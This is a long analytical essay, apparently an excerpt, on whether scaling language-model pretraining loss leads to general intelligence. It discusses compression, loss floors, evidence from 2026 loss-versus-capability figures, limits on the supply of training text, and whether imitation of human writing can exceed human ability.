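Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best code for a message of probability p has a length of about −log₂ p bits, so likelier messages get shorter codes. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain how arithmetic coding uses a language model's probabilities to compress text to almost exactly this length. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual first token,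 divides that part among the possible second tokens, and continues this way to the end of the text. It then stores a short binary number that identifies the final interval. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text.

Good predictions leave a wide final interval, which a short number can identify. Take "The ice cream melted" again, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.002, 0.25 and 0.10 for the four words. Their product is 0.0000025, so the code takes about 19 bits, compared with 160 bits for the plain text at 8 bits per character. Raising the probability of "melted" to 0.40 saves 2 bits. The length of the code is the sum of the words' surprises in bits, so training a model to lower its loss is training it to compress text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses the same identity to build compressors from current language models.

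### How low the loss can go

The second premise is only that loss *may* reach the floor. The draft concedes that models could get stuck above it, when the only patterns left are too hard for them, and that there is little evidence either way. The scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues doesn't provide any, because its floor, E, is a constant fitted to the losses of real transformers. If transformers always got stuck above the true floor, the fit would give a higher E.

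Taken literally, the premise is probably false for any machine anyone could build. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), gives the example of a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". The result has a very short description, but it looks random to anyone without the key, and predicting it would mean guessing the key or breaking the cipher. A perfect predictor would have to find patterns of this kind in any encrypted strings in the training text.

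People can't break ciphers in their heads either, so the argument can use the weaker premise that a model only needs to find the patterns people find. Shannon tested how well people do this by asking them to guess the next character of a text, and estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney estimated about 1 bit, plus about 0.25 for punctuation and capital letters. Gwern put human performance nearer 0.7.

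But a model can reach numbers like these without being generally intelligent. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, to compress the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia file. It shrank the file to 8.9% of its original size, or about 0.71 bits per character. Hardly anyone would call that version of Llama 2 an AGI, even if Mahoney was right that a program would have solved the problem of building a language model if it compressed his Wikipedia benchmark as well as people could predict the text.

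The comparison favors the model, because it had probably seen many of the articles in training and the file is full of repetitive markup. The result also excludes the model's size, which was about 14 times that of the uncompressed file. Still, the argument has a gap, because a model can match people's average loss by knowing far more names, dates and stock phrases than anyone does, while reasoning much worse. Gwern's version of the human standard avoids this problem by requiring the model to predict as well as a person on *every* string, which is a far stronger condition than equal average loss.

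### From roses to detective novels

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) argued that compressing text optimally is harder than passing Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge as filling the gap in "Roses are ___". A machine that had the probability of every string people might write could calculate how likely a person would be to give each answer to a question, and then give each answer with that probability. The judge would be unable to distinguish its answers from a person's. Compression is harder because a machine might pass the game by always giving the most likely answer, while an optimal compressor has to get all the probabilities right.

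Mahoney also had some evidence that better compression draws on more knowledge of language. He scrambled a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping letters, words or phrases, and found that better compressors made more use of the grammar and meaning that the swaps destroyed. The best program at the time needed 1.94 bits per character to compress the original novel, well above the human range.

His conclusion was narrower than the AGI-complete premise. By AI he meant success in Turing's game, and he explicitly left out vision and robotics.

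In 2020, Gwern described how pretraining might push a model towards reasoning. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it down to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains become tiny. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things", understanding pronouns instead of picking "he" or "she" at random saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that a character died ten sentences ago saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

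Gwern summarized this as "The last bits are deepest." Once a model has learned spelling and common word associations, it can improve further only by learning harder things such as causality, logic and people's motives. This seems like an accurate description of what is left to learn. The fourth premise covers whether a real training run would pick up such a faint signal.

The most famous example came from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang the day after GPT-4's release. In Alan Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever describes a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the culprit, and the next word the model has to predict is the culprit's name. Sutskever argued that the model has to understand the book to do this well.

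Suppose a detective novel has six suspects. Solving the crime lowers a model's loss on the culprit's name from about 2.6 bits, which is the loss if it gives each suspect equal probability, to almost zero. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is a reduction of about 0.00003 bits per token.

A model could also name the murderer without following the clues. It could pick the least suspicious guest, as experienced readers do, or it could have been trained on a review that gives away the ending. It also has to predict the name the author chose, which in a badly plotted novel may not be the one the clues point to. But a perfect predictor would have to do well on every detective novel, including new ones with no reviews. Guessing from genre conventions would leave some uncertainty about the name, which following the clues would often reduce. The example works for the ideal predictor, though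 a high score on a few famous mysteries would prove very little.

Sutskever drew the stronger conclusion that the network learns a representation of the world that produced the text. That conclusion is about how the model works internally, and the argument about its ability doesn't depend on it.

### What text leaves out

Most writing records the results of thinking and leaves out the steps that led to them. A mathematician may spend months on false starts and then publish four pages. A model trained on those pages has no examples of the false starts to learn from, so it may not learn to do mathematics.

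One objection is that text often leaves out the work that produced it. For a perfect predictor, this makes the task harder, which helps the argument. If the next line of a proof depends on work that isn't on the page, the predictor must do that work itself or find another route to the same line. The objection has more force against a model that someone could train, which would have to work out the missing steps from their results. Sutskever said that asking a network to think out loud had proved extremely effective for reasoning, which suggests that missing steps were a real obstacle. People may also have thoughts that never affect anything they write. Text prediction doesn't reward a model for having them, but their absence would never show in its writing.

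Skills that people rarely put into words, such as swimming, recognising a face and recognising a new smell, raise a different problem. Mahoney, who gave these examples, replied that if you can test a piece of knowledge in words, a machine can learn it in words. A blind person, for example, can tell you that the sky is blue because somebody has told them. He doubted that anyone could devise a verbal test for swimming.

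Sutskever made the reply more quantitative. People hear perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, so they depend heavily on sight, whereas a model can be trained on trillions. Text-only networks represented red as closer to orange than to blue, although they had never been given images. He thought that visual information enters text slowly, so a large enough amount of text could substitute for images to some extent. He accepted that images teach some things that text does not capture.

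The results of Delétang and colleagues offer the argument some indirect support. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained mainly on text, compressed small greyscale image patches to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The specialised formats PNG and FLAC reached 58.5% and 30.3% respectively, but Chinchilla's figures again ignore the size of the model. So some of what Chinchilla learned from text about finding patterns carried over to images and sound. This transfer isn't automatic, since much smaller models trained only on Wikipedia made the same image data larger. A program can also compress speech well without having learned to hold a conversation.

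These replies limit the premise to abilities that show up in text. That limit is reasonable if AGI means broad intellectual competence, as it does for Chen and colleagues. Under the ten-ability definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, even a perfect predictor of text would not qualify as AGI, because it can't see or hear.

### Having an ability and displaying it

People make mistakes, and a perfect predictor of their text has to reproduce them. If a child who always forgets to carry writes "47 + 38 =" in an exercise book, the best prediction is 75, whereas in a textbook it is 85. nostalgebraist describes much of language modelling as working out which abilities *not* to reveal at a given point, and then making the mistakes the writer would make.

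This objection to the AGI-complete premise is weaker than it first appears. To predict both the exercise book and the textbook, a model must be able to add correctly and to reproduce this child's mistakes. The premise is only that the perfect predictor would *have* the abilities. It might not use them when asked, so someone who wants correct sums needs a prompt or further training that gets the model to produce them.

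The distinction also makes real models hard to assess. Nostalgebraist points out that in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 prompted with worked examples did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned on each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed, or the extra size had helped surprisingly little. In a later note in the draft, nostalgebraist cites a 2021 method that trains the prompt itself. It made GPT-style models competitive with BERT models of similar size, so ordinary prompts had not revealed everything those models could do. Nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

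Among today's systems, lower pretraining loss does not always go with greater displayed ability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below both o1 and o3.

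Sutskever would have attributed such differences to how well each model displays what it has already learned. He said in 2023 that the second stage of training teaches the model no new knowledge and only communicates what people want from it. That was before o1 and o3, and some of their gains from step-by-step reasoning probably go beyond displaying what they had already learned. The figures don't refute the AGI-complete premise, which concerns a perfect predictor, but they are a reason not to infer a real model's abilities from its loss.

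### The comparison with chess

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, although people once thought that playing chess at the highest level would take general intelligence. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, compared it with GPT-3, which did very well on language but arguably could not reason. He took this as evidence that optimising a system for text prediction is not enough to produce general intelligence, just as optimising Deep Blue for chess was not, though he thought the evidence was significantly weaker for GPT-3.

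The obvious reply is that a program can play chess perfectly without knowing about anything else, because everything that matters to the next move is on the board or in the rules. Predicting text requires broader knowledge, because people write about law, cooking and their families as well as chess. Another reply is that a different kind of network, trained on the same text, might have learned to reason where GPT-3 did not.

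Ngo's evidence is also out of date. OpenAI's systems began producing groundbreaking mathematics once their base model reached a loss of about 0.76, so we can no longer safely assume that language models can't reason. But those systems were trained with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction.

The chess comparison does little to weaken the argument about a perfect predictor. If some text can be predicted only by reasoning, a system that can't reason isn't a perfect predictor. The comparison does weaken the inference that a system is generally intelligent because it is very good at predicting text, since Deep Blue was very good at chess but used a method that no human player uses.

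### A result about an ideal limit

If all the replies succeed, the argument shows that a program that predicted human text as well as is theoretically possible would have most of the human abilities that writing draws on. It does not show how many parameters or how much text such a program would need, or when one could be built.

Theorists already had results of this kind. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 predictor is a mixture of every predictor that can be written as a computer program, weighted by program length as environments are in Legg and Hutter's measure. No computer can run this mixture, but Delétang and colleagues explain that its total surprise on any text would exceed that of any other program by at most that program's length in bits. If the best program for predicting human writing were ten billion bits long, then over a trillion tokens the mixture would do worse than that program by at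 most 0.01 bits per token, despite having no built-in knowledge of grammar or people.

AIXI, the top scorer on Legg and Hutter's measure, relies on this kind of prediction, and it is uncomputable too. Marcus Hutter found a version that a computer could run in principle, by limiting the length and running time of the programs it searches. Each extra bit of allowed length doubles the computation it needs. With a limit of 300 bits, far too few to encode a knowledge of English, it would already need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

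Gwern's early doubts went beyond the supply of text. The pretraining argument seemed "logically impeccable" to Gwern but felt like a magic trick. Text prediction might have been another method that solves AI in theory but needs a computer bigger than the universe. GPT-3, an experimental result that the argument had not predicted, changed Gwern's mind.

In his *Ph.D. Dissertation Status* page, Mahoney once used Shannon's range for human prediction to estimate that solving AI would take between 100 million and 10 billion characters of training text. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, several hundred times as much text as his upper estimate.

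## Whether general ability appears at a loss that can be reached

The fourth premise extends the enthusiasts' argument from a perfect predictor to models that someone could build. It is that, as loss falls within the range developers can afford to reach, models become more capable fast enough for larger ones to matter.

### The last sliver of loss

nostalgebraist described how this premise could fail even if the other three were true. Most of the abilities that people have in mind when they talk about AGI might appear only in the very last sliver of loss above the irreducible level. Models would then keep getting better at predicting text, perhaps for decades, without acquiring those abilities.

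Suppose careful reasoning helps predict only one token in a million, and lowers the surprise at that token by 2. It then lowers the average loss per token by 0.000002. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much compute such a gain could take. If developers divide their computing budget well between parameters and text, halving the distance to the floor takes about 90 times as much compute. Chinchilla's loss was 0.246 above the floor. Getting within 0.001 of the floor would take about 4 × 10^15 times Chinchilla's compute, and getting within 0.000002 would take about 10^33 times.

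This is a worst case, because it assumes that the model learns to reason after it has learned everything else. A real network learns many patterns at once, and reasoning that helps with one rare token may help with others, so reasoning could appear much earlier. A scaling law can't show whether it will, because the law predicts the combined effect of all the patterns a model learns, and the same smooth curve could result from learning them in very different orders.

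Measuring the loss more carefully wouldn't help much either. If the difference between two models' losses on each token has a standard deviation of 1, a tester would need about a trillion tokens to distinguish an average difference of 0.000002 from chance.

A benchmark score of zero looks the same whether the next model will have the ability or no affordable model ever will. Rising scores are also ambiguous, because larger models get better both at doing a task and at guessing which task the user wants done. nostalgebraist cites experiments by another pseudonymous researcher, janus, on translation from French. Without worked examples, GPT-3 sometimes just repeated the French. The examples seemed to help mainly by making it clear that the user wanted a translation.

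In 2021, the case for the fourth premise therefore rested mostly on GPT-3 seeming meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist wasn't sure that it was.

### Two old forecasts

In 2020, some people suggested that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough for AGI. The GPT-6 that OpenAI released in September 2026 was not the model they had in mind. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and three more hundredfold increases would give GPT-6 about 175,000 trillion parameters.

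Nobody has scaled up nearly that much. IT之家 reports that, by Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That figure is about 300 times the number GPT-3 took. The forecast was roughly right about the version number at which people would start to talk seriously about AGI having arrived, but developers reached that version number with far less scaling than the numbering implied and a great deal of post-training.

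In July 2021 nostalgebraist forecast nearly the opposite, that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal." They would automate routine language work. They would more often write text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but little would result from it, and they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not.

This view came partly from nostalgebraist's reading of tens of thousands of samples. In one, GPT-3 continued an encyclopedia article about a Harry Potter film. Dumbledore died but was later alive in the hospital wing, and the plot summary turned into a cheerful film review. Larger models stayed coherent for longer, but in nostalgebraist's experience they were just as incoherent once they failed. In the draft, nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would fail in the same way, a little less often.

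The mathematics of the loss also suggested gradual change. Because the loss is logarithmic, raising a token's probability from 1% to 2% lowers it as much as raising the probability from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards a model for becoming passable at whatever it does worst before it becomes excellent at anything. nostalgebraist concluded that scale rarely makes an ability appear suddenly. A note added that November weakened this conclusion. In preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, performance improved smoothly on two tasks but jumped on two others at around 100 billion parameters.

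The forecast was wrong about finished systems, which by late 2026 were producing groundbreaking mathematics. It is harder to judge for base models. But nostalgebraist had argued that prompting was a poor way to find out what a model could do, and that a better test was to train it on the task or put it inside a reinforcement-learning agent that earned rewards for using its abilities. Developers later did something close to this on an enormous scale, and the results were far more impressive than nostalgebraist had expected.

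### Abilities at each level of loss

The most detailed public evidence on the fourth premise comes from OpenAI. In the company's November 2026 post, Pachocki gave the losses of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data, and described the abilities that appeared at several levels of loss. In the table, the typical probability is e raised to the power of minus the loss, which is the average (geometric mean) of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

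| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that Pachocki linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| The model behind the mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| A future model | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

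He also linked losses below 0.8 to transformative abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model with a lower loss than any of the company's released models.

Small differences in loss add up over a whole document. For a program of 1,000 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 per token has a total loss 150 lower than GPT-4's, so it gives the actual program a probability about 10^65 times higher.

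Pachocki's evidence about mathematics is more informative than a single test score. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a loss of 0.76. If the lower loss produced these results, at least this ability did not require a loss too low to reach. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining research is conceivable as soon as 2027.

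Other abilities could still appear only close to the loss floor. Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is, and he expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. In this milder version of the last-sliver scenario, much of the remaining ability is close to the floor, but developers can still reach it.

He also concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare, because they use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. He adds that a given loss doesn't correspond to success at any task people care about, and that it leaves out advances made after pretraining. OpenAI also left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because, given what they were trained on, their ability to predict code was a poor guide to their general ability. The problem remains with newer models, because how well they predict one company's code is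 only indirect evidence of how well they would predict a legal argument or a novel.

### The bend in 2026

Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model, and placed the bend in February 2026. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate of improvement and about one year at the later rate. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

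Toby Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's loss is a measurement artefact, which is plausible partly because OpenAI has acknowledged that its test set is small. But Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also appears to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less obvious there, perhaps because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies are unlikely to have made the same measurement error at the same time, though one of the bends could still be exaggerated.

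Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, are another possible source of error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worry that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a total surprise of 910, for a loss of 0.91. If a new tokenizer splits the same program into 950 tokens, a model with the same total surprise has a loss of 0.96, although it predicts the program equally well. Without a correction, such a change would hide progress after GPT-4 by making the flat part of the curve look flatter than it was.

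Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, avoided this problem by testing a Microsoft model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer. Its loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with different tokenizers, he suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the total surprise by the original file's length in bytes and so doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text.

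### Ability without lower loss

The main difficulty is that OpenAI's systems improved enormously while their pretraining loss hardly changed, and this would be a problem even if the figures were perfectly comparable.

METR estimates the length of programming task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimates as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The task length grew eightfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while loss fell by 0.08. It then grew 45-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while loss changed very little. The estimates are noisy, but noise can't plausibly account for a 45-fold increase. Lee also points out that the tasks are well defined and easy to check, unlike much real work.

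GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between them to reinforcement learning. The timing of progress across the industry fits this explanation. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and leading companies put more effort into reinforcement learning.

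Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of its four measures, which used a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. If better text prediction had driven the acceleration in the other measures, there would be more reason to expect it on WeirdML too. The evidence is confounded, though, because developers began letting models use much more computation per answer at about the same time.

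By November 2026, nostalgebraist was also linking changes in the pace of progress to reinforcement learning. According to a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people credited Anthropic's speedup to AI systems helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggested that it might just be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which came later at Anthropic.

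In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index began to rise faster at the same time. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note of December 5, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use a long output, and progress in this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. Both indexes let models write at length, so they reflect progress in pretraining and in the use of long outputs. The researchers hypothesise that OpenAI was gaining more from long outputs before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, which could have kept the total rising at a steady rate.

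From 2023 to 2025, ability improved at an increasing rate, but loss did not fall any faster. Loss began to fall faster in 2026, with no matching change in the ability indexes. Although both have improved since 2022, their rates of improvement have often changed separately over shorter periods, so the shared trend alone does not show that one drives the other.

### How much comes from the base model

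Pretraining still mattered. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both normally answered without a long chain of reasoning, so comparing them makes the effect of pretraining easier to see. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored ten points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130 and 140. A better base model therefore seems to have raised the score about as much as the changes between those two Claude models did.

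GPT-4.5 took roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, which helps answer nostalgebraist's question of whether a noticeable gain would take ten times more compute or an impossible amount. Ten times seems to have been enough, although some of the ten points may have come from better post-training. Even so, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment and that it strengthened doubts about scaling inside AI companies. Reinforcement learning had already taken o1 further with no improvement in loss.

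What this implies for GPT-N depends on whether reinforcement learning brings out abilities that a base model already has or creates new ones. Pachocki thinks it mostly brings out existing ones. If so, a model of about GPT-4's quality would already have contained much of what made o3 good at reasoning, because the base models behind o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4. That would strongly support the fourth premise, since developers reached GPT-4's loss in 2023.

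nostalgebraist had an early argument for a similar view. Researchers could get the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only the bias terms, a small set of parameters that make existing patterns in a network more or less prominent. This suggested that fine-tuning mostly worked with what was already there. But the argument was about the modest fine-tuning of 2021. It may not extend to long reinforcement learning on hard problems, where a model can build on its own earlier successes.

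If reinforcement learning creates the abilities, the history since 2023 is much weaker evidence of what a larger base model could do. The most useful experiment would be to give identical reinforcement learning to base models with losses of, say, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.76, then test them on the same unsolved problems. OpenAI's change of model in mathematics resembles part of this experiment, but the newer model may also have had better post-training.

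The fourth premise now looks fairly well supported for a larger model with post-training, at least for abilities that developers can train and test. Better base models and more reinforcement learning have both produced large gains at a cost companies could afford. The case is weaker for a larger base model on its own, because the published losses come from base models while the most impressive achievements come from the finished systems built on them. Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which makes it useful for comparing base models, but no published loss shows that a base model alone could do the finished system's work.

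### The supply of human text

GPT-N also needs enough text to learn from. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The scaling formula, with the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, puts the loss of an infinitely large model trained once on 300 trillion tokens about 0.036 above the floor. In the last-sliver scenario, there is enough text if the abilities that matter appear 0.1 above the floor, but if they appear at 0.01, human text runs out first, and adding parameters can't make up for it. The constants describe one kind of text and one method of training, so 0.036 is only a rough guide. The GPT-6 that the old numbering implied, if trained at 20 tokens per parameter, would need more than 10,000 times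 the estimated stock of text.

Developers can get more out of the text they have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer datasets reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of about 12, and the newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Choosing and cleaning text well seems to have mattered more than improving the network.

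Their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the 10^26 that Kaplan gave as a ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models, so the proportions may be different for the largest models. Better selection also uses a limited supply of training data more efficiently but doesn't add to it. Reinforcement learning does, because a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. The shortage of human text therefore limits the plain GPT-N much more than a model with post-training.

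### What researchers expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for its 2025 report on the future of the field. The survey drew 475 responses, and 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

The survey is good evidence that most of those researchers doubted the enthusiasts' case at the time, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-N than the percentage makes it seem. "Current approaches" can include reinforcement learning and tools as well as text prediction, so a respondent who expected scaled-up text prediction alone to fail might still have thought the combination could work. Respondents may also have defined AGI differently. And the survey came at a low point for confidence in pretraining. The press had announced the end of scaling in late 2024, and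 OpenAI's loss did not start to fall quickly until 2026.

Scientists at the leading companies have more recent evidence, but they still disagree about how much of their models' ability to credit to pretraining. Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that new and surprising abilities come mainly from progress on text prediction, and he proposed using loss as a shared benchmark for general intelligence. Kaplan replied in December that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased ability with almost no change in loss, and that loss therefore misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki agrees about step-by-step reasoning, so the main disagreement left is whether the base model already had those abilities, which the loss figures published by both companies can't settle.

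## Whether a model trained on human writing can exceed the people who wrote it

Even if lower loss keeps bringing new abilities, there may be a limit to them, because people wrote the text that a language model learns from. The argument for such a ceiling is short:

1. Training rewards a language model only for matching what people wrote.
2. A model that matched human writing perfectly would perform as well as the writers, and no better.
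3. GPT-N would therefore be human-level at most.

The forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* rejects the argument that a model trained to predict human writing doesn't need to exceed human abilities, but gives two examples to show why it is appealing. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so no document contains it, and GPT-N can predict human writing without learning it. Likewise, if nobody can prove a very hard theorem, no document contains the proof, so GPT-N doesn't need to be able to prove it.

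GPT-N might be AGI even if it could not exceed human ability. A commenter on the post points out that human experts specialise, so a model that only equalled the best expert in each field would be far more capable than any one person. It would easily meet a standard based on a well-educated adult's intellectual work. The limit matters more for OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to outperform people, and for the top level of the Google DeepMind scale, which requires a system to outperform all humans.

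### Imitator, predictor and simulator

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a language model is trained on a harder task than imitation. It has to predict what a particular author will write next, which can take more intelligence than the author needed to write it. A model that only imitated people would seem to be limited to their level of ability.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever writes the list can pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8,633, 89, 97". The model sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors. With primes of several hundred digits, writing the list is still easy, but predicting it is far beyond any known method on an ordinary computer. Similarly, researchers learn the results in a scientific paper by running an experiment, while a model that has read only the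 methods section has to predict them. A writer can also spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

Predicting a mistake can also be harder than making it, as when a child forgets to carry a digit while adding. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who portrays a person's errors without being as error-prone as that person.

Yudkowsky then called it a mathematical truth that the model's task is harder than being a human. Several commenters thought this went too far, because the difficulty of a task depends on how well you have to do it. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is harder than getting by as a typical person, but predicting it passably is not. Yudkowsky endorsed a weaker reading, that text prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. This refutes the ceiling argument as a claim about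 what training rewards, but it doesn't show that training will produce those improvements. For example, nobody expects a network to learn to factor 300-digit numbers from web pages.

People also wrote not quite all of the text. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. People may have posted the games, but a model could predict the moves well only if it could play chess at Stockfish's level. Records of share prices and experimental results also depend on much more than the person who typed them.

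Even a superhuman predictor would usually produce human-level text, because that is what it predicts. The researcher janus therefore preferred to call such a model a simulator. A comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes a definition of a simulator as a model that can play out, token by token, any process its training text describes. The prompt determines who is writing, so the same model could play weak chess after the opening of a beginners' game and strong chess after the opening of a Stockfish game.

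Such a model would produce work better than anyone's only if prompted to imitate a writer who has never existed. One commenter on the GPT-N post imagined a prompt announcing a thoroughly verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved. GPT-N might continue with a valid proof, but every such announcement up to then had been mistaken or fictional, so a good predictor might well write a plausible but wrong proof, even if it could have found a correct one.

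None of the three names shows how capable the model is. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are predictors in the same sense, but they predict their next sensation instead of the next token. If so, calling something a predictor doesn't by itself show that it is less capable than a person.

### People against models at predicting tokens

By 2022, language models were better than people at next-token prediction. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where players guessed each token in a random passage of web text and saw the right answer after each guess. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. The smallest model tested, with about 1/1,400 as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every player.

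Practice didn't help much. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. They couldn't tell whether this was because people had struggled with the other tokens or because the selection favoured the players.

A second game tested probabilities instead of single guesses. Each of 54 players saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and chose from eleven options the probability that the first was real. From 1,640 comparisons, the researchers estimated that people had a higher perplexity than even that small model. This result is less reliable, because people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities and some players found the scoring confusing.

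So text prediction did not level off at human performance, but a model can be superhuman at its training task without being superhuman at anything that people value. GPT-2, for example, was much worse than people at writing coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing and prediction are different skills, because a writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including rare names and odd formatting. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that, as with average loss, the models may have won partly by knowing more facts, and that a model can beat people at predicting text and still plan badly.

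### Strong chess from weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether imitation can also produce better performance at something people care about. They first proved a version of the ceiling argument. Suppose each expert is equally likely to answer any given question, and a model matches the mixture of their answers perfectly. If software then samples answers according to the model's probabilities, the model's average score equals the experts' average score, so it can't beat the best expert.

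The solution is to change how the software picks an answer, which depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each answer with the probability the model gives it. As the temperature falls, the software increasingly favours the likelier answers, and near 0 it almost always picks the likeliest.

If each player finds the best move in a chess position 60% of the time, and the other 40% is spread thinly over many weaker moves, a model that has learned these frequencies gives the best move a probability of 0.6. At a temperature of 1, the model is right 60% of the time, like the players, and gets through ten such positions without a mistake only 0.6% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it in effect plays the move that would win a vote among the players. It is right every time because no single wrong move is nearly as common as the right one.

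Voting depends on the mistakes being different, as these invented positions show:

| How 100 players would move | Model at temperature 1 | Model near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 find the best move, 40 scatter over others | Right 60% of the time | Always right |
| 40 find the best move, 60 fall into the same trap | Right 40% of the time | Always wrong |
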